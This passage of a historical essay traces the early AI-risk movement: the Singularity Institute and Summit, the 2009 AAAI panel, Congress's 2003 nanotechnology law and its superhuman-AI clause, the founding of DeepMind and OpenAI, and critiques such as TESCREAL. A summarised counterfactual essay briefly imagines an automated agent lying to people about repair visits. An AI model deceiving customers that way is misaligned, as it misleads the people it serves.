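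The Summit became an annual event. According to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), it attracted about a thousand people, was beginning to make a profit, and had received coverage from *Time*, *Scientific American* and *The New York Times*. The plan also explains that famous speakers mattered because they made it easier to recruit others. But speakers did not necessarily agree with the organisers, and not all the attention was friendly. In the plan's opening letter, the Institute proudly quotes an article in which Jaron Lanier wrote that such ideas had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley". It does not mention that the article was called "The First Church of Robotics" and that Lanier was complaining about a new religion.

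The best result came from philosophy. The institute invited David Chalmers to the 2009 Summit, which led to his paper on the Singularity. The paper put a careful version of the institute's central argument into an academic journal, and the institute's plan lists Chalmers first among speakers who had gone on to do important work relevant to its mission. Other philosophers felt obliged to answer him, but few of those who answered were in a position to build an AI.

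The word "Singularity" caused the same trouble that "transhumanism" had caused Walker. Kurzweil had made it famous, and he used it for a forecast, based on steadily accelerating technology, that Yudkowsky did not share. On his website, Yudkowsky says the term has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and asks readers to forget it. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had helped to found. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a more academic-sounding name.

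In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute made publishing research its first priority, partly to "improve the credibility of our organization" and so make it easier to raise money and work with talented researchers. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had cared much less about mainstream respect.

### The AI researchers' answer

Philosophers, an astronomer and a judge could make the subject respectable, but the claim was about computers, so the response of computer scientists, which came in 2009, mattered most. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 on limits to early genetic engineering.

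In its interim report that August, the panel expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. It recommended more research on how to check the behaviour of complex programs, so that they would produce fewer surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

For people seeking standing, this was progress. The main American society of AI researchers had considered Good's argument, though it had rejected it without really answering the people who were making it. None of the panel's members came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, and the report gave hardly any reasons for its scepticism. It suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Horvitz told *The New York Times*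 that some technologists' ideas now resembled the religious belief in the Rapture. The panel was at least partly responding to public excitement, which Kurzweil and the Summits had done more to create than Bostrom's papers.

### What the comparison with Yudkowsky can show

The careers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that credentials may have affected their standing. Both were Extropians who left school to teach themselves, but Bostrom then went to university and studied philosophy, mathematics, physics and computational neuroscience, while Yudkowsky never attended. Both concluded that a superintelligence would keep whatever goal it started with and that the first one might determine the future. By the end of 2005, Bostrom directed an institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky worked for a charity he had helped found.

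But the two texts that they were circulating in the spring of 2001 differed in almost every way that could matter:

| | *Existential Risks* | *Creating Friendly AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A philosopher teaching at Yale | A researcher at his own institute |
| Subject | Every threat to humanity, with one paragraph on badly programmed AI | How to design a benevolent AI |
| Form | A journal article | A book-length web document |
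| Publisher | A journal with referees | The author's institute |
| What it asked of readers | More research and public debate | Acceptance of a new theory of AI design |

Readers who preferred Bostrom may have been impressed by his Yale affiliation. They may also have found it easier to agree that extinction deserves more research than to accept a new theory of how minds work. Bostrom wrote for people who thought about ethics and policy, while Yudkowsky wrote for people who might build an AI. The second group was harder to win over, and Bostrom did not win it over either in those years. Timing also makes the two harder to compare, because most of Bostrom's success came after 2005, when AI research was recovering and Rees and Posner had already published their books.

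A credential also reflects training. Years of academic training taught Bostrom to define his terms, keep a paper to six pages and mention the limits of an argument. Yudkowsky lacked that training, and a doctorate without it in 2001 would not have made *Creating Friendly AI* any shorter.

Credentials clearly mattered for getting jobs and funding. Oxford would not have hired Bostrom without them, and without the Oxford post he would probably never have got money from Martin. It is much less clear that they made anyone believe the argument. Finding out would have required sending the same paper to similar readers under two different names, which nobody did.

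An exchange from 2007 is slight evidence that Yudkowsky's informal style put some readers off. blakestacey, a moderator on a web forum that is very hostile to Yudkowsky, has reposted it. Carl Shulman had written that AI with badly specified goals was the greatest danger to humanity and recommended two of Yudkowsky's articles. A reader was inclined to agree, but wanted something more rigorous. He had been sending people Yudkowsky's work, including the chapter on AI for Bostrom's forthcoming book, and reported that "their informality fails to impress". Shulman asked whether he had read Bostrom. The reader was describing only his own acquaintances, but according to him the writing put them off even a chapter that Bostrom had chosen to publish.

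## Seeking a hearing in government

Officials in Washington heard about superhuman AI several times before 2008, usually from Ray Kurzweil or through Bill Joy's essay. The subject nearly always came up in discussions of nanotechnology, on which the government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

In 2002 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Two of its officials, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, had edited the report after a workshop in December 2001. They expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and the study of the mind to merge. Some contributions would have suited the Extropians' list. Warren Robinett, who had designed video games, argued that if a mind is only data running on a processor, it can be sent as a signal and reach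 Mars in less than an hour. But the report was mainly about how technology could improve people, and it contained little about machines with dangerous goals of their own. More conferences and books followed, but no programme on controlling superhuman AI.

### The hearing of April 2003

In the spring of 2003 the House Committee on Science was preparing a bill to give federal nanotechnology research a permanent legal basis. On 9 April it questioned four witnesses about how the research might affect society. The hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), includes a staff briefing paper that summarised Joy's essay. The staff noted that many experts thought the essay belonged in science fiction, but granted that it had energised the debate. They gave similar space to *Prey*, Michael Crichton's recent novel about swarms of intelligent, self-replicating robots.

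Kurzweil spoke first. He told the committee that machines were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a part 3,000 nanometres wide would after twenty years have a width of

$$\frac{3000}{5.6^2} \approx 96 \text{ nanometres}$$

which is just inside the limit of 100 nanometres that some definitions of nanotechnology use. He expected most technology to be nanotechnology by the 2020s, and computers to have more computing capacity than the human brain. He rejected Joy's relinquishment, as he had before, because he thought it would require a totalitarian state and would drive the research underground.

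He took some comfort from computer viruses. People had once feared that self-copying software would destroy computer networks, he said, but programmers had kept it to a nuisance, even though their industry was unregulated. Langdon Winner, a political scientist, objected that a computer virus stays inside computers, whereas the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the biosphere. The comparison is weaker still for superhuman AI, because antivirus programmers are about as clever as virus writers, but a superhuman AI would be cleverer than anyone defending against it.

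Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, then raised a subject the other members had not, the creation of a new intelligence. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", since it had produced the hydrogen bomb. He wondered whether the next intelligence would be humanity's offspring, its competitor or a bit of both, and he asked each witness how many years it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than that of any known human.

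Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said 45. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute said 25 to 30, and added that she was surprised the question had come up there. Winner hoped the answer was never. He thought the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that its money might help create a successor to the human species. Kurzweil replied that people would merge with the technology, enhancing the species rather than replacing it. The chairman then called on the next member.

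A committee of Congress had asked about superhuman AI, and three witnesses had told it to expect such a machine within half a century. In that exchange, nobody explained why the machine might be dangerous, beyond the general idea that it might compete with us. Peterson knew people who could have explained the danger, but she had come to talk about nanotechnology.

### The clause on AI

The committee met on 1 May to amend the bill and accepted, by voice vote, Sherman's proposal to require research on the social effects of nanotechnology to cover "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence". The House Committee on Science's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), credits him with the amendment, as does a trade journalist's account from the day of the meeting, Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*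 (2003).

Sherman explained his thinking in *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), an article in The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress. Warnings from scientists and from novelists such as Crichton had prompted him. He asked whether we would recognise a 900-pound creature with two 50-pound brains as one of us, and whether we would play soccer with it. He seemed to find genetic engineering more worrying than computers. He said that living things are already self-aware and ambitious, but that nobody knew whether programmers could make a computer that was.

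This was less reassuring than Sherman supposed, because Bostrom's paperclip-making machine would be dangerous without any ambition in the human sense. Sherman had come to the subject through Kurzweil, whom he cited at the hearing, and through the general alarm about nanotechnology. There is no sign that he knew of the argument developed on the mailing lists.

The House and Senate agreed on a common text in November, and President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on 3 December. The law lists concerns that the federal nanotechnology programme must consider as the technology develops. They include "the potential use of nanotechnology in enhancing human intelligence" and, in the final version of Sherman's clause, "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The main American society of AI researchers did not set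 up a panel to consider superhuman AI until five years later.

Little came of it. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Democrat from Texas, had also proposed setting aside five per cent of the money for research on social and ethical questions, which was roughly the share in the Human Genome Project. The bill authorised about $2.36 billion over three years, so this would have come to

$$0.05 \times \$2{,}361.5 \text{ million} \approx \$118 \text{ million}$$

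The committee voted it down. Money alone might not have been enough, because when the National Science Foundation invited proposals on the social effects of nanotechnology in 2001, it received few and funded none. In 2005 it funded two university centres on nanotechnology in society, one in Arizona and one in California, but neither made superhuman AI its main subject.

In its report, the committee had also asked for work on technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today", but agencies did not have to follow this advice. The clause itself remains in force, unchanged, in the amended text of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2023).

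### The Singularity reaches the Joint Economic Committee

In March 2007 the Joint Economic Committee, which advises both houses of Congress, published *Nanotechnology*, a twenty-page study, under the name of its senior Republican, Jim Saxton. The study adopted four stages of development that Roco had described, the last ending in 2020, and added a fifth called "The Singularity". The Foresight Institute's *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology* welcomed the study and named a staff economist, Joseph Kennedy, as its apparent author.

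Kennedy, if he was the writer, began with a mathematical mistake. He wrote that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where its growth rate becomes almost infinite. But a quantity that doubles every eighteen months is still finite at any date. It could reach infinity in a finite time only if each doubling took less time than the one before, as in the sum that Yudkowsky had sent to the man from *Fortune* in 1996.

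The rest of the passage was a fair summary of Kurzweil, whose latest book was its only source. It named three assumptions behind the forecast: that competition will keep driving technology forward, that intelligent machines will start making discoveries too complex for humans, and that technology can solve most of today's problems.

Kennedy also answered Joy's fear of an intelligence superior to ours that might not act in our interest. He thought Joy was probably right about where technology was going but wrong to expect harm from it, because its benefits had always far outweighed its dangers and society had eventually found ways to manage even the worst of them. Kennedy did not address Bostrom's 2002 objection to this trust in trial and error, which was that nobody learns from an extinction.

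He did observe "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" about long-term threats to humanity's existence. More than three years after Congress had passed a law that mentioned superhuman AI, policymakers were discussing whether tiny particles might be toxic and how to consult the public. Kennedy did not recommend that they discuss long-term threats instead, and his study does not seem to have led to any hearing or bill on AI.

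### Eric Drexler's nanotechnology

With better credentials and a clearer request, the AI group might have fared much as Eric Drexler did with officials. He had a doctorate from MIT, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and a technical book, *Nanosystems*. In 1992 he testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore, soon to be vice-president. His 1986 popular book, *Engines of Creation*, made nanotechnology famous. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, later said reading it had started his interest in the field.

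Drexler's supporters also proposed safety rules. In 2000 the Foresight Institute published guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, and Nanotechnology Now reprinted the principles. Under these principles, a machine that copies itself must not be able to do so in the open environment, designers should avoid letting such machines evolve, and the instructions they copy should be free of errors. The institute suggested ways to achieve this, such as making a machine depend on a fuel that does not occur in nature, or encrypting its instructions so that they turn to nonsense if they mutate.

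An inspector could check whether a machine runs on an artificial fuel. The Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, published a year later, contained nothing so easy to check, and Hibbard made roughly that complaint about them. Sherman persuaded the House committee to order a study of safe nanotechnology, with topics that included self-copying machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. The overlap with Foresight's guidelines suggests that he or his staff had read them, though that is a guess.

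At the April hearing, Peterson asked that physicists with no stake listen to Drexler's supporters and critics, and then report on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Until someone settled that, she argued, nobody would fund the work or study its consequences properly. David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, turned the request into an amendment, which the committee accepted. The amendment called for the National Academy of Sciences to identify the main technical barriers, seek a consensus on feasibility and, if the technology was feasible, estimate when it might be ready for commercial use.

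### The dispute with Smalley

By then Smalley had become Drexler's most important critic. Drexler had proposed "assemblers", machines smaller than a cell that would hold reactive molecules in position and join them in a chosen order. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley gave two reasons they would not work. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that many atoms take part in a chemical reaction at once, so an assembler would need many fingers to control them, and the fingers, also made of atoms, would not all fit. The second, the problem of sticky fingers, was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

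Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of that kind. Every living cell contains ribosomes, he argued, which build proteins to an exact plan without gripping each atom, so molecular machines that build things must be possible. Smalley accepted this but pointed out that ribosomes work in water and can only make things that are stable in it. He asked how anyone would make steel or a silicon chip that way. Drexler answered that his machines would need no liquid, because they would move parts into place as a factory does. Smalley thought this ignored how chemistry works, and accused Drexler of frightening children with tales of self-copying robots.

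*Chemical & Engineering News* put this exchange on its cover on 1 December 2003, two days before Bush signed the Act. By then the study Peterson wanted had been altered.

| Proposal | House committee, May 2003 | The Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI as a topic for research | Accepted | Kept, with clearer wording |
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing | "Molecular self-assembly" |
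| Safety study | Seven topics, including AI | Six topics, including AI |
| Citizens' panels on nanotechnology | Rejected | Named as one way to consult the public |
| Five per cent for social and ethical research | Rejected | Absent |

In self-assembly, molecules form a structure by themselves, as soap molecules form a film. Chemists already knew that this worked, so Congress could learn very little about Drexler's machines from a study of whether self-assembly was feasible.

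Mark Modzelewski, spokesman for the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, said the reason was that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*). Rawstern (2003), the editor of Nanotechnology Now, protested that the Act deliberately left out molecular nanotechnology. A newsletter quoted in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* notice reported that even sceptics had thought it fair to let Drexler's side make its case "or forever hold their peace". But Glenn Reynolds, a law professor and Foresight director, called the Act "a nano-victory".

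### Dismissed for bad reasons, or rightly doubted?

Drexler's supporters could point to money as a motive for disowning him. The federal nanotechnology initiative requested $464 million for 2001 and $849 million for 2004. Most of this paid for chemistry and materials science, since the official definition of nanotechnology had grown to cover almost anything with parts smaller than 100 nanometres, including particles in sunscreen. The people who received the money had good reason to fear being associated with robots that could consume the world. Several members of the committee worried aloud that nanotechnology would meet the same public hostility as genetically modified food. Peterson herself told them that fear of the distant technology was spreading to the near-term one, and disowning Drexler was one way to stop that, whether he was right or wrong.

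But there were good reasons to doubt him. Nobody had built an assembler or anything close to one. Colvin told the committee that most academic researchers in the field saw substantial problems with self-copying machines, and that none of the initiative's official goals included them. Peterson said she had looked for a substantive technical argument against molecular manufacturing for more than twenty years and had not found one, though Smalley had published two eighteen months earlier. Drexler had responded to both, but a chemist could reasonably want to see an experiment before accepting his answers.

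The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the Academy, restored part of what Congress had taken from Drexler. For *A Matter of Size* (2006), its committee chose to consider self-assembly and also systems that could build complex objects with molecular precision. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would perform, and recommended funding experiments that might find out. Its conclusion supported neither Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible nor Peterson's estimate that a well-funded project could reach its goal in ten to fifteen years.

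The scientists' doubts were therefore reasonable, but the change to the study was not, because it avoided a question that Congress could have had answered for very little money. Drexler's standing got his side a witness, an amendment and eventually a fair technical review. It did not get him funding, because a Nobel laureate with more standing disagreed with him and the rest of the field had a lot to lose. Drexler was well known to journalists and legislators, which was partly why the field wanted to keep its distance from him.

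The AI clause went through the same negotiations without much trouble and became law in 2003. Its wording became more explicit along the way, changing from "nonhuman" intelligence to intelligence beyond human capacity. Probably nobody fought it because it cost nothing, threatened no one's grant and didn't require anyone to do anything in particular.

### Why the AI group asked for so little

Nobody from the Singularity Institute, which was still looking for staff, testified in April 2003. Part of the reason was political, since the Extropians had begun as strong libertarians and did not naturally look to the government for help. But the community also included James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association, who was on the left and wanted public programmes to make new technologies safe and available to all.

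Fear of regulation also mattered. Yudkowsky predicted that a nanotechnology law would end up covering AI, but he was only partly right. Sherman added AI to one such law, which funded research and imposed no restrictions.

American tax law is a weaker explanation. A charity may lobby only to a limited extent. Under one common way of measuring this, it may spend up to 20 per cent of its first $500,000 on lobbying, and at most a quarter of that amount on urging the public to press for a law. A charity that spent $100,000 a year could therefore use

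$$0.20 \times \$100{,}000 = \$20{,}000$$

for lobbying, with no more than $5,000 of it for appeals to the public. The Singularity Institute took in less than that in 2003, so its allowance would have been small. But expert advice that a committee requests in writing does not count towards the limit, and Foresight was a non-profit too.

The institute also had nothing specific to request. Winner asked for panels of ordinary citizens, which the Act mentions, and Peterson asked for a review by physicists. Yudkowsky could not ask for a safety standard, because he had already argued that an inspector could not recognise Friendliness, and he thought a ban was impossible. He could have asked for research grants, since the Act called for research on his subject. But an official would have wanted to know who should receive them, and in 2003 hardly anyone at a university was working on the problem.

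Peterson's testimony illustrates another reason for caution. Her institute had spent years thinking about the dangers of molecular manufacturing, yet she warned Congress that it would be "militarily disastrous" if the democracies failed to develop it first, and suggested that the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project that everyone could watch. She may have been right about nanotechnology, but a similar appeal about AI might have helped to start the race that Vinge feared.

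Sherman had still asked for a warning. He told The Hill that Einstein had alerted President Roosevelt to nuclear weapons only six years before the United States used them, and that "the Einsteins out there" owed Congress more notice this time. Einstein had made specific requests in his 1939 letter. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, to secure a supply of uranium and to speed up the experiments. The government acted on these requests, and the resulting work led to the bomb.

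## What the early choices led to

Critics say that the people who worried early about AI helped to start the race to build superhuman machines by drawing rich and clever people's attention to them, much as Einstein's letter warning Roosevelt about the bomb helped to get one built. This charge depends on a short chain of acquaintances, and journalists have documented most of the links.

### From the Singularity Summit to DeepMind

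Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, had worked for Ben Goertzel at Webmind around 2000 and later posted on SL4. He finished a doctorate on the mathematics of superintelligent machines in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. On Halloween 2009 he spoke about machine superintelligence to fifty people at a transhumanist meeting in London. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the last of Legg's 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

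Legg shared the institute's worry but not its strategy. He wrote in 2009 that it seemed to be betting on a single, tightly controlled design, and that this meant almost certain failure. He would have preferred a parent organisation that backed several promising teams, dropped the ones that stalled, and worked on safety in the background until one team made serious progress. In 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year or so of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate.

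Between those two statements, he co-founded a company to build such a machine. His partners were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had once been the world's second-best chess player under fourteen, and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do, but few investors were interested in 2010.

According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than eighty interviews, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million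 (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind and became its first major investors.

Thiel could be approached because the institute had courted rich donors from the start and he had become one. A millionaire was now funding a serious attempt to build AGI, as Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000, although someone other than Yudkowsky was making the attempt.

The institute's warnings also reached Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. He told GiveWell (2011) that he did not know much of the institute's research. He valued the institute because it was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention.

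Metz and colleagues report that, about two years after Thiel's investment, Elon Musk told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that he wanted to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. In 2000, Bill Joy had made much the same point about leaving Earth, but it was new to Musk, who soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

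Google then bought DeepMind for $650 million. Facebook had offered the founders more money for themselves, but it would not agree to ban military use of the technology or to have an independent board oversee any AGI. Musk lost what influence he had over the company. He had also quarrelled with Google's Larry Page, who expected many kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win, and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. In late 2015 Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI. Dario Amodei and others there came to think it had grown too commercial, and in 2021 about fifteen of them started Anthropic.

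The founders of all three companies included people who thought powerful AI was dangerous and trusted themselves with it more than they trusted their rivals. Yudkowsky says he noticed this attitude among AI builders, and in himself, in about 2002.

### Would others have built it anyway?

Altman made the best-known version of the charge in early 2023, when he wrote that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post quoted by the newsletter Smoking Robot. He added that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject.

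Altman was needling a critic, so his remark is not ideal evidence. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had said that, as far as he could remember, he had never met Altman, so any influence on Altman would have come through Yudkowsky's writing or other people. But Altman has also said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile.

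The profile also mentions regular encounters with employees of leading AI companies who say, somewhat sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. In 2003 Yudkowsky had wanted to write about rationality to attract talented people to his project. His writing did attract them, and some went to work for MIRI, but others took jobs at OpenAI and Google.

There is also good evidence that others would have built AI anyway. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. They held an auction instead, and Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind all bid. DeepMind dropped out early, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he wanted to work for Google. The three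 larger companies could see from the network's results that it was valuable, and did not need to hear it from anyone on the AI-risk mailing lists.

Thiel had also lost interest by then. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because backing it was so contrarian, but by late 2012 he thought further investment too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description for 2012, and most people trying to raise money for AGI at the time would have agreed. If Thiel was even roughly right, a single introduction could make a large difference for only about two years, and Yudkowsky made his at the start of that period.

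It is less clear what the big companies would have done with neural networks. The companies had obvious uses for image recognition and translation, but pursuing those is different from setting out to build a general intelligence. That ambition also had sources outside the mailing lists. Legg has said that he formed his view of when AGI would arrive after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which was widely sold in bookshops.

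*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an alternative history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman and nobody took AGI seriously. In it, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Language models reach offices in 2025 as dull infrastructure, sold by cloud companies that leave safety to their customers. When an automated agent lies to people about repair visits, the company apologises and buys a better dashboard. Then somebody notices that bigger models work much better, and by 2027 companies are building them very fast, but nobody is in the habit of asking what might go wrong.

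This essay accepts that the early community sped things up at first. Its defence is that a late start would have led to a faster finish, because computers would have kept improving in the meantime. Suppose that the price of computing halves every two and a half years and that companies begin to spend heavily on large models five years later than they really did. The same money then buys

$$2^{5/2.5} = 4$$

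times as much computing, so the first large models are a bigger jump and people have less time to get used to them. But five years is also a long time in which to do safety research, if anyone is doing it.

The essay's comparison is unfair because it imagines a world where nobody is worried about AI, which removes the worried people along with the companies they inspired. Yudkowsky could have kept writing about the dangers of AI in 2010 without introducing anybody to Thiel. To judge the introduction, we would need to compare our world with one that had the warnings but not that investment, and the essay does not describe such a world. It does acknowledge near the end that "none of this is evidence".

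People in the community have tried to guess the size of the effect on the speed of AI development. In one exchange, the guesses ranged from six months to more than a decade, which is too wide a range to be a useful estimate. Another member thought that, whatever the effect on speed, having DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead was clearly better than having a hedge fund or an ordinary technology company there.

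That depends on whether the founders' worries changed what their companies did, and the record is mixed. DeepMind got its conditions into the sale, which a founder who cared only about money would not have sought. Its ethics board met in August 2015, and four months later one attendee was backing a competitor. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

The early community seems to have helped DeepMind start when it did and helped inspire OpenAI. Nobody can know how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result, or whether the world is safer or more dangerous for it, because we can't observe what would have happened without the community. In 2011, Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

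### An email from 1996

The community also left a public archive, which includes an email that Nick Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996.

Bostrom was then in his early twenties. The subscribers were discussing whether to state things in deliberately offensive ways, and he gave as an example a crude sentence saying that black people are less intelligent than white people. He wrote that he thought the sentence was true but that most people would hear it as an expression of hatred, and he spelled out a racial slur to show what they would hear.

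On 9 January 2023 he published the email with an apology, because he had heard that somebody was searching the archives for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it completely and said that it did not represent his views, either in 1996 or in 2023. He wrote that he had also apologised on the list within a day of sending it. Many readers found the new apology inadequate. He regretted the slur without qualification, but said only that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was not his field and that he would leave the question to others.

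Oxford investigated and, by Bostrom's account, told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The affair damaged him and embarrassed his institute, but the institute's troubles with Oxford had begun earlier.

The email is good evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write at twenty-three, and some evidence of what he expected his fellow subscribers to tolerate. It is not evidence about whether a superintelligence would keep its original goal, and readers can check that argument without knowing who wrote it. But Bostrom has also asked the public to trust his judgement about what would be good for humanity as a whole, and readers deciding whether to trust it may reasonably want to know whom he respected.

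### Eugenics and utopia

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat the email as part of a much larger story. Gebru is a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the movement and is now one of its fiercest critics. They set out to explain why so many companies are trying to build AGI when nobody asked them to.

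TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists look forward to humanity spreading through the universe and merging with machines. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's later writing. Effective altruists try to find the ways to do the most good, and longtermists hold that the distant future matters enormously because so many people may live in it.

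Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The people who founded and funded the AGI companies drew heavily on these seven ideologies.
2. The ideologies share members, money and a vision of utopia, and they descend from transhumanism.
3. Transhumanism descends from the eugenics of the early twentieth century, which ranked people by supposed quality and tried to breed better ones.
4. The pursuit of AGI therefore carries eugenic attitudes with it, and it harms people who are already badly off while claiming to benefit everyone.

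The history behind the first three steps is partly sound. The DeepMind story supports the first. The third also has some support, since Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom briefly considered whether "dysgenic" pressures might make humanity less intelligent because clever people have fewer children. He did not think this likely to matter, as average IQ scores had been rising and genetic engineering would probably arrive first.

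The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher founded much of modern statistics, and all three were committed eugenicists, but a medical researcher who calculates a correlation is not practising eugenics. A critic has to show that the later ideas kept the objectionable part of the earlier ones. Gebru and Torres try to do this by pointing out how often these writers treat intelligence as one quantity on which people, animals and machines can all be ranked. The observation is useful, because Chalmers's definitions of AI+ and AI++ need some such scale, and so does talk of making people "smarter". Once a critic has found the assumption through its history, they can criticize it directly without relying on that history.

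Knowing this history also helps where the early writers built their own hopes into a definition, as Bostrom did with existential risk. Someone who hears a politician use the term will probably think only of extinction, which is narrower than what Bostrom meant.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on intellectual ancestry. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a statement of what it is for and the conditions in which people will use it. AGI is supposed to do anything, anywhere, so no such statement exists, and Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test it for safety. They would have researchers build systems with a defined purpose instead. Their conclusion about testing is similar to Yudkowsky's old claim that no inspector could check an AI for Friendliness.

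James Hughes, a former secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They complained that the argument turned many quarrelling groups into a single conspiracy and left out socialists such as the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who had imagined transformed human beings long before the Californian libertarians did.

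The mailing lists confirm the quarrelling. In 1998 Hanson, More and Yudkowsky disagreed about nearly everything important, and More and Yudkowsky still do. Gebru and Torres's bundle groups people who want to build AGI as fast as they can with people who want governments to forbid it. Gebru and Torres can reply that many of the second group would still like a superintelligence eventually, if somebody could make it safe. That is true of Yudkowsky, but for anyone deciding whether to allow the next large AI model, the disagreement over whether to forbid AGI matters more.

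### A community that trains its own experts

In April 2024 the same journal published a more measured study of the movement, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how people in AI safety form their beliefs. They qualitatively analysed four of the community's activities: its web forums and career advice, its forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, its research, and its prize competitions.

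Ahmed and colleagues found that the activities that produce the community's knowledge also recruit and keep its members. A student might read a forum, get career advice from a charity with a similar outlook, win a prize for an essay that members judge, and then take a job that members fund. Ahmed and colleagues call the result an epistemic community, political scientists' term for a network of experts who share values and beliefs about what causes what. Its members now work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so officials hear their ideas from several sources at once.

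The community's main forum, LessWrong, grew out of a blog on which Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote. The habit of arguing at length online, under their own rules and mostly with each other, goes back further, to the mailing lists.

The study has no comparison group, however. Climate scientists and central bankers also train their own successors, share assumptions and give each other prizes, and outsiders do not usually take that as a sign that they are wrong. Nor does the community only reward agreement. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its mind about the risks of AI. (FTX collapsed two months later, so it was not the best test of whether paying for critics works.)

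What the study does show is how to count the community's opinions. Suppose that somebody gives a warning a 10 per cent chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert then sounds the alarm, and this expert is three times as likely to do so if the danger is real. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If a second expert has looked into the matter separately and agrees, they become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 \times 3 = \frac{9}{9}$$

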